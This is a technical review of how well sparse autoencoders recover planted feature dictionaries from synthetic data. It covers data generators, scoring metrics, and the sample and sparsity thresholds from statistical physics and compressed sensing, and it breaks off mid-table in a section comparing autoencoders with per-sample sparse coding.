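# How well sparse autoencoders recover known dictionaries from synthetic data

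## How a planted-dictionary experiment works and how recovery is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, such as a language model. It has a single hidden layer and must rebuild each activation vector from only a few active hidden units, or latents. Each active latent adds one fixed direction to the reconstruction. Researchers hope that these directions match those the larger network uses to store features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French".

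The method addresses a problem called superposition. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on sparse inputs and found that the networks used nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they had dimensions. Features stored this way interfere with each other. If the cosine between two feature directions is 0.1 and one feature is active at strength 2, a reading along the other direction gives 0.2 even though that feature is absent. Sparsity limits the interference because most other features are inactive on any given input.

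Nobody has a list of the true features of a trained language model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that researchers estimate the features from activations and then judge the estimates indirectly, for example by how well a verbal description predicts when a latent fires. These indirect scores can mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) constrained parts of an SAE to random values and trained the rest on real language-model activations. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72.

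In a planted-dictionary experiment, the experimenter picks the feature directions, generates data from them, trains the SAE on the data alone, and then compares the directions it learned with the planted ones. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe such a test as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails on data that really are sparse sums of directions is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is much weaker evidence that the SAE will work there, since real activations may not have that form.

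### The generator

Nearly all the experiments build their data in the same way.

1. Draw m random directions f₁, …, fₘ in d dimensions and scale each to length 1. This set is the planted dictionary, and it stays fixed from then on.
2. For each sample, choose at random which features are active, k of them on average.
3. Give each active feature a random coefficient aᵢ, and set all other coefficients to zero.
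4. Add up the result, x = Σ aᵢfᵢ, with random noise on top if the experiment calls for it.

The learner sees only the sample x. Suppose d = 2 and there are three features, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8). With f₁ active at 1 and f₃ at 0.5, x is (1.3, 0.4). But 1.3f₁ + 0.4f₂ gives the same point, also with two active features, so the learner can't tell from this sample alone which pair produced it. Recovery depends on having enough dimensions for the number of active features, and on having many samples that the same dictionary must fit.

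The experiments differ most at step 2. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. In one version, every feature fires independently with probability 0.00625, so 20 are active on average. In another, the probabilities range from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add correlations by drawing correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature, and switching a feature on when its number passes a cut-off. They also arrange many features in trees, where a child can fire only if its parent does. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early test of the method by an AI safety company, already had correlated features and unequal frequencies, with twice as many features as dimensions.

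The distribution of the coefficients also matters. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) draws them uniformly between 0 and 1, so some active features contribute almost nothing to the data. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) draws them between 1 and 2, so every active feature contributes clearly. *Phase Diagram and Approximate Message Passing for Blind Calibration and Dictionary Learning* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2013), whose predictions serve as a benchmark for these experiments, uses Gaussian coefficients, which can be negative. An SAE's latents usually cannot, so the theory matches the experiments only loosely on this point. The theoretical model also includes Gaussian noise, which most of the SAE experiments leave out.

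### The autoencoder

An SAE has w latents. In one common form the encoder computes their activations z from a sample x, and the decoder turns z back into a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets many of the entries of z to zero. The columns of D are the decoder directions. These are what the experimenter compares with the planted dictionary. Training adjusts all the parameters to reduce a loss

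‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z),

where S penalises codes that are not sparse and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some versions add a further term that keeps latents from falling permanently silent. The number of latents active per sample, on average, is the SAE's L0.

The main types of SAE differ in how they keep L0 low.

The standard, or L1, type uses a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and takes S to be the sum of the activations. This penalty shrinks the activation even when a latent has the right direction. If the true coefficient is a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

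A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each sample and zeroes the rest, instead of using a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch, so only the average number kept per sample is fixed. If the activations are 0.9 and 0.5 on one sample and 0.3 and 0.2 on another, TopK with one latent per sample keeps 0.9 and 0.3, while BatchTopK with the same average keeps 0.9 and 0.5 and zeroes both activations on the second sample.

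JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes any input above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.8 comes out as 0.8, whereas a plain ReLU with an offset of −0.5 would return 0.3. A penalty still controls how many latents fire.

A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss instead. It reconstructs the sample from the first few latents alone, then from longer and longer runs of latents, up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors from all these reconstructions, which pushes common, general features into the early latents. Most Matryoshka SAEs in these experiments use BatchTopK for sparsity.

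All of these types require the experimenter to choose L0, directly or through λ, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that a wrong choice leads to wrong features.

### One pass or one optimisation per sample

An SAE computes its code in a single pass through an encoder that it trained on many samples. This is amortised inference: the cost of learning to infer is paid once and spread over all later inputs. Classical sparse coding works out each code afresh. Given a dictionary D, it looks for the code that minimises

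½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the last term is the sum of the absolute activations. This is per-sample inference. A standard algorithm for it, FISTA, starts from z = 0, takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error, moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, and repeats, with some momentum to speed things up. Barin-Pacela and colleagues put the usual number of iterations at 100 to 300.

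The encoder and FISTA can disagree when directions overlap. Suppose f₁ and f₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and x equals f₁. An encoder that measures the overlap of x with each direction gets 1 for the first feature and 0.3 for the second. A threshold can remove the false 0.3, but then the encoder also misses samples where the second feature really is active at 0.3. FISTA can avoid this problem because once f₁ accounts for the sample, almost nothing is left for f₂ to account for. Researchers call the resulting difference in quality the amortisation gap.

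FISTA needs a dictionary to compute codes. "Oracle FISTA" uses the planted one, so it shows how well inference could work if learning were perfect. "DL-FISTA" learns its own by alternating between finding codes for the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to fit those codes. An SAE has two disadvantages relative to oracle FISTA, an unknown dictionary and a one-pass encoder. DL-FISTA has only the first, so including it in the comparison helps separate their effects.

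### Symbols, samples and widths

Five numbers describe an experiment: the data dimension d, the number of true features m, the learner's width w, the average number of active features k, and the number of distinct samples p. Theoretical results depend mostly on three ratios, delta = d/m, rho = k/m and pi = p/m. The literature uses other letters for these quantities, and the same letter can mean different things in different papers.

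| Quantity | Symbol | Krzakala and colleagues | Barin-Pacela and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Plascencia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data dimension | d | M | d_y | D | n |
| True features | m | N | d_z | N | m |
| Learner's width | w | N (same as true number) | d_h | L | M |
| Active features per sample | k | K | k | L0 | no symbol |
| Distinct samples | p | P | p | no symbol | no symbol |
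| d/m | delta | alpha = M/N | delta, but over d_h | no symbol | no symbol |
| k/m | rho | rho = K/N | rho | no symbol | no symbol |
| p/m | pi | pi = P/N | no symbol | no symbol | no symbol |

The physicists use M for the data dimension, while Plascencia uses it for the learner's width. The meaning of rho also varies. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, define it as the number of active features divided by the number of measurements, which is k/d. For one of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' settings, with d = 47, m = 100 and k = 10, rho is 0.1 in the notation used here and 0.21 in Donoho and Tanner's.

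The number of distinct samples is easy to confuse with the amount of training. Plascencia generated 262,144 samples and trained each SAE for 200,000 updates. In a variant with random batches of 4,096, that comes to about 3,100 passes over the same data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on 200 million samples in batches of 1,024, which works out to about 195,000 updates. That is nearly the same number of updates, but with about 760 times as many samples. Only the number of distinct samples, p, enters the theoretical thresholds. Each new sample adds constraints on the dictionary, while another pass over old samples only gives the optimiser more time to use the existing ones.

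The learner's width needs the same care. Krzakala and colleagues assume that the learner knows how many features there are, but in practice nobody does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for a dictionary of 16,384 features because, they argue, SAEs for language models are always too narrow. A learner this narrow cannot have a separate latent for each feature, however well it is trained.

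### Scores for directions

Most scores start from the cosine between a decoder direction and a true feature, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so the experimenter must first decide which latent to compare with which feature.

Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which Conjecture used, finds the latent closest to each true feature and averages their cosine similarities. It works for any width because it ignores surplus latents. One-to-one matching is stricter because it can use each latent only once. It picks the pairing of features and latents with the highest total cosine similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm.

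Suppose there are two perpendicular true features and three latents, with these cosines:

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Feature 2 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Latent A points halfway between the two features and is the closest latent to both, so it counts as a partial recovery of each, and MMCS is 0.71. A one-to-one matching can use A only once. The best such matching pairs A with feature 1 and C with feature 2, for an average of (0.71 + 0.30)/2, or about 0.51.

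MMCS is never lower than the matched average when the learner is at least as wide as the true dictionary, but it can be lower when the learner is narrower. Suppose there are four true features and two latents. Each latent matches a different feature exactly, and the other two features have a best cosine of 0.1. MMCS is then (1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.55. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over matched pairs only, so their score is 1 even though half the dictionary is missing.

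An average also hides how the cosines are spread. Ten features with a cosine of 0.7 each have the same mean as five at 1.0 and five at 0.4, but in the second case the learner has found half the dictionary and in the first none of it. Many experimenters therefore count the features above a threshold. The threshold is arbitrary. A cosine of 0.8 allows an error of up to 37 degrees, 0.9 allows 26 and 0.95 allows 18. Plascencia's criterion is among the strictest. A run recovers the dictionary only if a one-to-one matching puts every feature at 0.95 or above. He also records a "split" when two working latents reach 0.95 with the same feature.

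Low cosines also need a baseline, because random directions do not score zero. In 64 dimensions, the best of 256 random latents has a cosine of roughly 0.35 with any given feature, by a standard estimate for random vectors. An MMCS of 0.5 there is a modest improvement over random latents.

### Scores for codes

A sparse autoencoder can learn the right directions and still compute the wrong activations, so some scores measure the activations. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), as Barin-Pacela and colleagues use it, correlates each latent's activation with each true coefficient across many samples, finds the best one-to-one matching and averages the correlations of the matched pairs. The scale of a latent's activations doesn't affect the score. If a feature's true coefficients on four samples are 1, 0, 0 and 2, a latent with activations of 0.5, 0, 0 and 1 has a correlation of 1. A latent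 with activations of 1, 1, 0 and 2, which include one false alarm, has a correlation of 0.85.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the same name, MCC, for the average cosine between matched directions. The score on directions and the score on codes can differ a good deal for the same SAE. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports both, using the same matching. In one of its easier settings, an L1 SAE reached 0.98 on directions but only 0.83 on codes.

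Support precision and recall depend only on which latents fire, not on the size of their activations. If features 3 and 7 are active and the latents matched to 3, 5, 7 and 9 fire, recall is 2/2 and precision is 2/4. An SAE that fires all of its 100 latents when 10 features are active has perfect recall and a precision of 0.1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue for reporting these figures alongside the cosines, because a low MCC on codes can come from a bad dictionary or from a good dictionary with an encoder that picks the wrong latents.

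Explained variance, the share of the data's variance that the reconstruction reproduces, is the only score that also works on real networks, but it is a poor measure of recovery. Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with the correct width and L0 in the equal-frequency version of their experiment. It explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. With so many latents in only 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 wrong directions comes fairly close to almost any sample.

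### Sharp transitions and gradual improvement

A recovery curve plots one of these scores against a quantity such as the sample ratio. Theory predicts that such a curve can have a threshold. For the planted problems that physicists study, *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) defines a threshold as a point where a measure of performance, or its slope, is discontinuous in the limit where the number of unknowns goes to infinity and the ratios stay fixed. For dictionary learning without noise, Krzakala and colleagues calculate that the smallest achievable error jumps from a nonzero value to zero at a critical sample ratio. With enough noise, the error falls smoothly instead.

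Experiments have finite size, so a measured curve has no true jump, but its slope can get steeper as the system grows. One random instance of the problem may have a few more active features than average, and another may have a few directions that happen to overlap. Instances therefore succeed at slightly different points, and their average is a smooth ramp. The relative variation between instances shrinks as the system grows. If each of 100 features is active with probability 0.1, about 10 are active, give or take 3. With 10,000 features, about 1,000 are active, give or take 30, so the relative scatter falls from 30% to 3%.

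Work on related recovery problems has measured this effect. In Donoho and Tanner's experiments on compressed sensing, where the dictionary is known and only the code is missing, the success rate drops sharply close to the theoretical curve even when signals have only 200 entries. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) places the transition where half of the random instances succeed, and estimates its width by fitting a logistic curve. *Optimally Tuned Iterative Reconstruction Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) describes a transition zone that narrows as size increases, as a theorem proves it must. According to *The Phase Transition of Matrix Recovery from Gaussian Measurements* (2013), the width shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the size, while the centre moves much less. A zone 0.10 wide at size 100 should then be about 0.05 wide at size 400 and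 0.01 wide at size 10,000.

A practical test for a real transition is to run the experiment at several values of m, with the other ratios fixed, and plot the score against the ratio of interest. The curves steepen towards a step as m grows if the transition is real, but keep the same gentle slope if recovery merely improves with more data. A steep curve at a single value of m is weak evidence either way. Barin-Pacela and colleagues see the curves steepen for oracle FISTA as they raise m from 50 to 200.

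The choice of score can also create or hide a sudden jump in recovery. If extra data raises every cosine from 0.94 to 0.96, the fraction above 0.95 goes from 0 to 1, while MMCS rises by only 0.02. Unequal feature frequencies can smooth out a jump. In a million samples from the long-tailed generator of Korznikov and colleagues, the most common features appear about 63,000 times and the rarest about 3 times. Even if each feature became learnable after a fixed number of appearances, features would reach that threshold at different dataset sizes, so overall recovery would rise gradually.

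## The thresholds that statistical physics and compressed sensing predict

Statistical physics predicts how many samples a learner needs to find an unknown dictionary. Compressed sensing predicts how many features can be active at once before an algorithm picks out the wrong ones, even if it has the true dictionary. Experimental results can be compared with both predictions.

### Counting measurements against unknowns

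Each sample supplies d numbers, so p samples supply dp measurements. The dictionary has m directions with d entries each, which makes md unknowns. Every sample also has k active features with unknown coefficients, which adds another kp. Exact recovery requires at least as many measurements as unknowns:

dp ≥ md + kp

Collecting the terms in p gives p ≥ md/(d − k). In the ratios delta = d/m, rho = k/m and pi = p/m, the smallest sample ratio that satisfies this is the counting threshold:

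pi* = delta/(delta − rho)

With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 active per sample, delta = 0.5 and rho = 0.2. Each sample supplies 50 numbers, and determining its own coefficients takes 20 of them. The other 30 help constrain the 5,000 dictionary entries, so the learner needs 5,000/30, or about 167, samples, which is 1.67 per feature. The physics papers use these values of delta and rho as their standard example.

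The formula also equals d/(d − k), so the threshold depends only on the ratio k/d. It is close to one sample per feature when few features are active, and it rises without limit as k approaches d. Once k reaches d, no amount of data is enough, because each sample adds at least as many unknowns as measurements.

The count leaves out the choice of which k features are active. This is valid for noiseless data, because an exactly measured real number can hold any amount of information about a discrete choice. But finding the right choice may still take an enormous amount of computation.

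Counting gives only a lower bound, because having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution. Early proofs guaranteed one only with far more data. *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima, 2013) cites a proof that requires (k + 1) samples for every way of choosing k features from m. In the example, that is about 10²² samples instead of 167.

### The best possible learner

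Krzakala and colleagues asked what the most powerful learner could do with the data. This Bayes-optimal learner has the generator's exact rules and unlimited computing time. It computes the probability of every possible dictionary and set of codes given the data, then averages over them all. No other method has a smaller mean squared error on average.

According to their calculation, this learner recovers everything exactly from noiseless data once pi exceeds pi*, so the lower bound from simple counting is also sufficient. Sakata and Kabashima reached the same result independently. In the example, the error jumps to zero at 1.67 samples per feature.

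Both groups used the replica method to compute the average of log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the learner's probabilities add up to 1. Averaging a logarithm over random data is very hard, but averaging Zⁿ for whole numbers n is manageable, because Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the problem that share the same data. Physicists work out a formula for this average, extend it to fractional n, and let n shrink to zero, where (Zⁿ − 1)/n becomes log Z. Nobody has proved that this extension is valid in general.

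The calculation produces a function called the potential. Its inputs are an error on the dictionary and an error on the codes, and its highest point gives the errors of the Bayes-optimal learner. Sakata and Kabashima's formula shows why the threshold matches the count. If the learner allows for a tiny misfit of variance τ, the potential at the correct solution behaves like

(g/2) ln(1/τ), with g = (delta − rho)pi − delta.

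Multiplying g by m² gives dp − kp − md, the surplus of measurements over unknowns. As τ goes to zero, ln(1/τ) goes to infinity, so any surplus makes the correct solution infinitely higher than all others, while a deficit rules it out.

### Why an efficient algorithm needs more samples

A Bayes-optimal learner is impossible to run at any useful size, but approximate message passing is a practical substitute. It keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every dictionary entry and every coefficient, and updates each one in every round from the current values of the others. Krzakala and colleagues calculate that, in very large systems, this is equivalent to steepest ascent of the potential, starting from no knowledge of the dictionary.

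An algorithm that only climbs stops at the first peak it reaches. If the potential has a lower peak at a large error and a higher one at zero error, message passing gets stuck on the lower one. Sakata and Kabashima give the sample ratios at which the peaks change in the example with delta = 0.5 and rho = 0.2:

| Samples per feature | Bayes-optimal learner | Message passing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.67 | No exact recovery | No exact recovery |
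| 1.67 to 2.0 | Exact recovery | Stuck with no knowledge of the dictionary |
| 2.0 to 3.84 | Exact recovery | Stuck at a partly correct dictionary |
| Above 3.84 | Exact recovery | Exact recovery |

At 2.0 samples per feature, which is 1/delta, the state of no knowledge stops being a peak, so the algorithm can start to learn. At 3.84, the intermediate peak disappears and only the correct solution remains. Physicists call this message-passing threshold the spinodal. It is the point at which a metastable state, such as supercooled water, can no longer persist. With 100 features, reaching the threshold takes 384 samples instead of 167.

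The two thresholds divide the sample ratios into three regions. Recovery is impossible below the first threshold. Between the two, recovery is possible but hard, because the data determine the dictionary but message passing cannot find it. Above the second, recovery should be tractable.

Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization*, show how the gap between the counting and message-passing thresholds changes with the fraction of active features, rho, when delta is 0.5. As rho goes to zero, the counting threshold falls to 1 but the message-passing threshold falls only to 2. As rho rises to 0.317, the message-passing threshold goes to infinity, while the counting threshold reaches only 2.73. Above that value of rho, message passing cannot find the codes even if it has the true dictionary, so more samples do not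 help.

Starting from a rough copy of the dictionary would lower the message-passing threshold but leave the counting threshold unchanged. Kabashima and colleagues find that the two thresholds meet as the copy becomes nearly perfect, provided that rho is below 0.317. The hard region therefore comes from the difficulty of the search, not from a lack of information in the samples.

Nobody has proved that every efficient algorithm fails in the hard region. Kabashima and colleagues expect message passing and "a large class of other known algorithms" to fail there, based on experience with similar problems. Their calculation does not cover an SAE trained by gradient descent. Still, if an SAE's recovery curve jumps at all, it is more likely to do so near the message-passing threshold than near the counting threshold.

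Some SAE experiments use far more data than either threshold requires in this example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 200 million samples for 16,384 features, or about 12,000 samples per feature. A shortage of samples would be unlikely to explain failure at such ratios, at least for features that fire reasonably often.

### How noise removes the jump

The potential also explains why enough noise removes the jump. With a little noise, the potential still has two peaks and the error still jumps, but to a small value comparable to the noise variance instead of to zero. With more noise, the two peaks merge, so message passing can reach the best available solution and the error falls smoothly as the amount of data grows.

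A modest amount of noise is enough to remove the jump. With delta = 0.5 and rho = 0.2, Kabashima and colleagues find no jump at a noise variance of 0.01. In their scaling, the signal has a variance of 0.2 per measurement, so the noise variance is 5% of the signal variance. A smooth recovery curve from noisy data is therefore compatible with the theory. If the experiment has no noise, a smooth curve could instead come from small problem size, unequal feature frequencies, or an algorithm that behaves differently from message passing.

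### A learner that minimises reconstruction error

An SAE searches for a single dictionary that reconstructs the data well, rather than averaging over all possible dictionaries. An earlier analysis, *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima, 2012), comes closer to this. It studies a learner that minimises the squared reconstruction error while keeping the total number of nonzero coefficients fixed. This learner resembles a BatchTopK SAE with a perfect optimiser and no encoder, except that its coefficients can be negative.

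Such a learner can go wrong because an incorrect dictionary may also fit the data perfectly. For each sample it can choose which directions to use, and this choice gives it extra freedom, much like additional adjustable coefficients. When the learner uses the correct sparsity, the analysis puts the effective fraction of adjustable coefficients for a wrong dictionary at

rho + 0.798 v exp(−v²/2),

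where v is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability rho/2.

For 100 features in 50 dimensions with 10 features active, v is 1.645 and this formula gives an effective number of coefficients of about 44 per sample. That is less than the 50 measurements, so a wrong dictionary will fail to fit with enough samples. Their formula for the required sample ratio gives about 255 samples per feature, compared with a counting threshold of 1.25.

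With 20 active features, the effective number rises to about 65, more than the 50 measurements. A wrong dictionary can then fit any number of samples perfectly. Sakata and Kabashima leave open how much data this learner would then need to find the true dictionary, or whether an amount proportional to m could be enough.

Their later Bayes-optimal analysis closes this gap in principle, since the optimal learner needs only 1.67 samples per feature here. A learner that minimizes only reconstruction error needs more because it cannot distinguish between dictionaries that fit equally well. The Bayes-optimal learner also uses the known distribution of the coefficients, and it assigns almost all of its probability to the true dictionary.

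The figure of 255 is uncertain because the 2012 calculation assumes a simple structure for the set of solutions, and the physicists themselves found that this assumption breaks down. They suspect the true requirement is lower. But the mechanism does not depend on the exact figure, and it helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct its data fairly well but recover almost none of the right directions, as in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues.

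### The L1 rule for a known dictionary

Giving the learner the true dictionary removes the need for many samples, since it can solve each sample separately. It still has to find the active features, and L1 sparse coding, the problem that FISTA solves, can do so only if there are enough dimensions. A common approximation for random dictionaries is the L1 rule:

d ≥ 2k ln(m/k)

A rough argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose that k features are active with coefficient 1. Each overlaps with any given inactive feature by a random amount with variance 1/d, so the k overlaps add up to a false signal with variance k/d. Among m inactive features, the largest false signal is about √(2(k/d) ln m), which stays below the true signal of 1 only if d exceeds 2k ln m. This condition applies to a simple one-pass threshold. L1 optimisation accounts for the active features and so removes part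 of the interference, which reduces ln m to ln(m/k).

For 100 features, the rule requires 46 dimensions when 10 are active and 64 when 20 are active. The standard example has only 50 dimensions, so it fails the rule with 20 active features.

Donoho and Tanner's phase transition gives the precise threshold for large random dictionaries. In the plane with axes d/m and k/d, a curve separates the region where L1 minimisation finds the correct sparse code for nearly every sample from the region where it nearly always fails. When the dictionary is very overcomplete, the curve approaches k/d = 1/(2 ln(m/d)), which matches the L1 rule to leading order.

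At moderate overcompleteness, the rule is stricter than the true transition. The curve also depends on whether coefficients can be negative. The following limits are for 100 features in 50 dimensions, calculated from the formulas above and the published curves:

| Method, given the true dictionary | Approximate limit on active features |
|---|---|
| L1 rule | 12 |
| L1, Donoho–Tanner curve, coefficients of either sign | 19 |
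| L1, Donoho–Tanner curve, nonnegative coefficients | 28 |
| Message passing with the correct Gaussian prior | 32 |
| Counting measurements and unknowns | 49 |

The second row agrees with a remark by Krzakala and colleagues that L1 minimisation would do very badly in the standard example, even with a perfectly known matrix, because 20 active features are just past the transition. Most SAE experiments use nonnegative coefficients, and an L1 method that exploits the sign could then handle 20 active features. L1 coding should therefore easily handle a planted-dictionary experiment that satisfies the L1 rule, and it may still handle one that narrowly misses it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured where the transition falls for oracle FISTA.

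The L1 rule does not apply directly to an SAE, which has a harder problem because it must learn the dictionary and compute codes in a single encoder pass. But an SAE could learn some correct directions even if its codes are often wrong. Failing to satisfy the rule is therefore a reason to expect poor recovery, but does not prove that the directions are unrecoverable.

### How far to trust the predictions

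The physics results describe an idealised problem of infinite size, with delta, rho and pi fixed. Experiments that fix the number of active features while the dictionary grows don't match this setup, because rho shrinks as m grows. The physics results also assume that, besides the number of features, the learner is given the correct sparsity and the exact distribution of the coefficients, neither of which an SAE has.

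The counting threshold does not depend on the distribution of the coefficients. The message-passing threshold of 3.84 applies to Gaussian coefficients with mean zero. Kabashima and colleagues note that their method could also treat nonnegative coefficients, but the threshold would then need a separate calculation.

Even for the idealised problem, Kabashima and colleagues present their formulas as conjectures, because their method treats the messages that reach each variable as independent although the variables are densely connected. They had reason for confidence because two different calculations gave the same equations, and mathematicians had already proved similar predictions for compressed sensing with a known dictionary.

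Direct tests only partly supported the predictions. Krzakala and colleagues ran their algorithm on an easier problem in which the learner starts with a noisy copy of the dictionary. With initial errors of about 1% and 10%, the results approached the predictions as the system grew. But the deviations due to finite size grow in proportion to the initial uncertainty about the dictionary. In full dictionary learning that uncertainty has no bound, and the algorithm did not work at the sizes they could test. The 2016 paper refers readers to a related algorithm, BiG-AMP, for a robust implementation. The threshold of 3.84 is a theoretical prediction that the original algorithm never reproduced in an experiment.

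Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues (2021) later found an error in the theory itself. In *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising*, they report that the earlier calculations ignored correlations that remain important at infinite size. Three of the four physicists also wrote the 2013 paper. The 2021 paper expands the potential as a series and shows that stopping at the second term gives the old formulas. The third term is not zero, so the old formulas are approximations. The equations meant to track message passing are also inexact.

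Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024), in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*, partly rehabilitate the old approach. They study a related problem in which the learner sees a noisy version of a matrix multiplied by its own transpose. Their simulations use matrices whose entries take only two values. When the signal is weak, the details of those entries do not matter and the old approach gives wrong answers. Above a critical signal strength, the learner can in principle recover the hidden matrix, and they conjecture that the old equations are exact in that regime.

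Barbier and colleagues' results on computation are less encouraging. Above the transition, a sampling algorithm beat a simple standard method only if it started from the correct answer, and they found no tractable region even with a very strong signal. If sparse dictionary learning behaved the same way, the tractable region above 3.84 would not exist. But sparse dictionary learning differs in important ways, because the learner can collect more samples of the same dictionary, the codes are sparse, and the dictionary entries are continuous, a case they leave open.

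The debate has not overturned the main scaling result. *Graphical model for factorization and completion of relatively high rank tensors* (2025) still cites both the error-minimising and the Bayes-optimal analyses as showing that the required number of samples grows in proportion to dictionary size. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), which develops a more refined replica calculation for neural networks, agrees that the original method neglects important correlations.

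The counting bound is the safest of these predictions because it does not rely on the replica method. No learner can expect to recover a generic dictionary exactly from fewer measurements than unknowns. The claim that the optimal learner succeeds immediately above the bound is less certain, and the exact position of the message-passing threshold is even less certain. We would learn little about SAEs from an experiment that differs from 3.84 by a factor of two, but a failure with hundreds of times more data would be informative.

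### Message passing and autoencoders on the same data

A literature search found no study that compares a trained SAE with message passing on the same planted dictionary, which would be the most direct test. The nearest comparison is in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026). The data contain two hidden directions instead of a dictionary, and the autoencoder has only one hidden unit, which uses the same direction to encode and decode.

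Each sample is mostly Gaussian noise, plus a random amount of each of two hidden directions. The first direction has extra variance, so principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variance, can find it. The second has no extra variance and is uncorrelated with the first, so PCA can't find it. The two amounts are still related, though. In the main example, the amount of the second direction is positive when the amount of the first is large in magnitude, and negative when it is small in magnitude.

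In this example, message passing starts to recover both directions at one sample per dimension. It performs as well as the Bayes-optimal learner, so there is no hard region. A linear autoencoder, which is equivalent to PCA, starts to recover the first direction at the same point but never recovers the second.

Nonlinear autoencoders can find both directions. Conde Mendes and colleagues calculated the best solution for several activation functions and checked the predictions by training autoencoders in 2,000 dimensions. Autoencoders with ReLU and several similar functions recovered the second direction, while those with a tanh function did not. In this simple case, the threshold for an autoencoder depends on its activation function. The message-passing threshold is a lower benchmark, since all the nonlinear autoencoders they considered needed more samples than message passing to begin recovering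 anything.

The size of that gap may not carry over to SAEs. The hidden amounts in this model are not sparse, and recovery requires only a cosine above zero between the learned direction and the true one, whereas an SAE must find and separate many overlapping directions. The model still reproduces a familiar problem in a setting with exact formulas. The linear autoencoder has a lower reconstruction error on new data than the nonlinear ones, even though it never finds the second direction.

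## Sparse autoencoders against per-sample sparse coding as dimension, data and sparsity vary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs and ran FISTA on the same kind of planted data, varying the number of dimensions, samples, features and active features in turn. Oracle FISTA shows a sharp transition, as compressed sensing predicts. DL-FISTA, which has to learn its dictionary, also recovers nearly everything in small problems once it has enough samples. The SAEs stay far below both on the plotted score. Part of the gap comes from SAEs that were hardly sparse, and part from what the score measures.

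### The data and the learners

The samples are noiseless, with coefficients drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The paper allows at most k active features per sample, while *Data Generation*, a page of the code's documentation, specifies exactly k. The difference hardly matters, since a feature with a coefficient near zero contributes almost nothing to the sample.

The paper mainly studies new combinations of familiar features, so its training data leave some combinations out. When feature 1 is active, the other active features come from the first half of the dictionary in training and from the second half in the held-out test data. A method that has not separated feature 1 from the features that usually appear with it in training will make mistakes on the test data.

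According to the paper, training samples without feature 1 draw their features from the whole dictionary. According to the documentation, they draw only from the first half, which would make the other half impossible for any learner to find. The results must come from the paper's version, because one SAE matched about 90% of the planted directions.

The comparison includes oracle FISTA and DL-FISTA. DL-FISTA starts from a random dictionary and, according to the documentation's *Methods* page, refits it by least squares in every round. The comparison also includes ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and matching-pursuit SAEs, all with the correct width, w = m. The matching-pursuit SAE picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. The last learner is a linear probe, a supervised baseline trained by ridge regression to predict the true coefficients from the sample.

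The main score is MCC on codes. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for combinations like those in training. Even a random dictionary scores above zero. In one experiment with 100 features, DL-FISTA began at an MCC of about 0.30 on the held-out combinations, before it had learned much, so an SAE with an MCC of 0.4 has made only modest progress.

### Varying the number of dimensions

In this sweep, Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied d/m for dictionaries of 50, 100 and 200 features, with 3, 5 or 10 active at once. The L1 rule, d ≥ 2k ln(m/k), puts the transition for oracle FISTA at these values of d/m:

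| Features (m) | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
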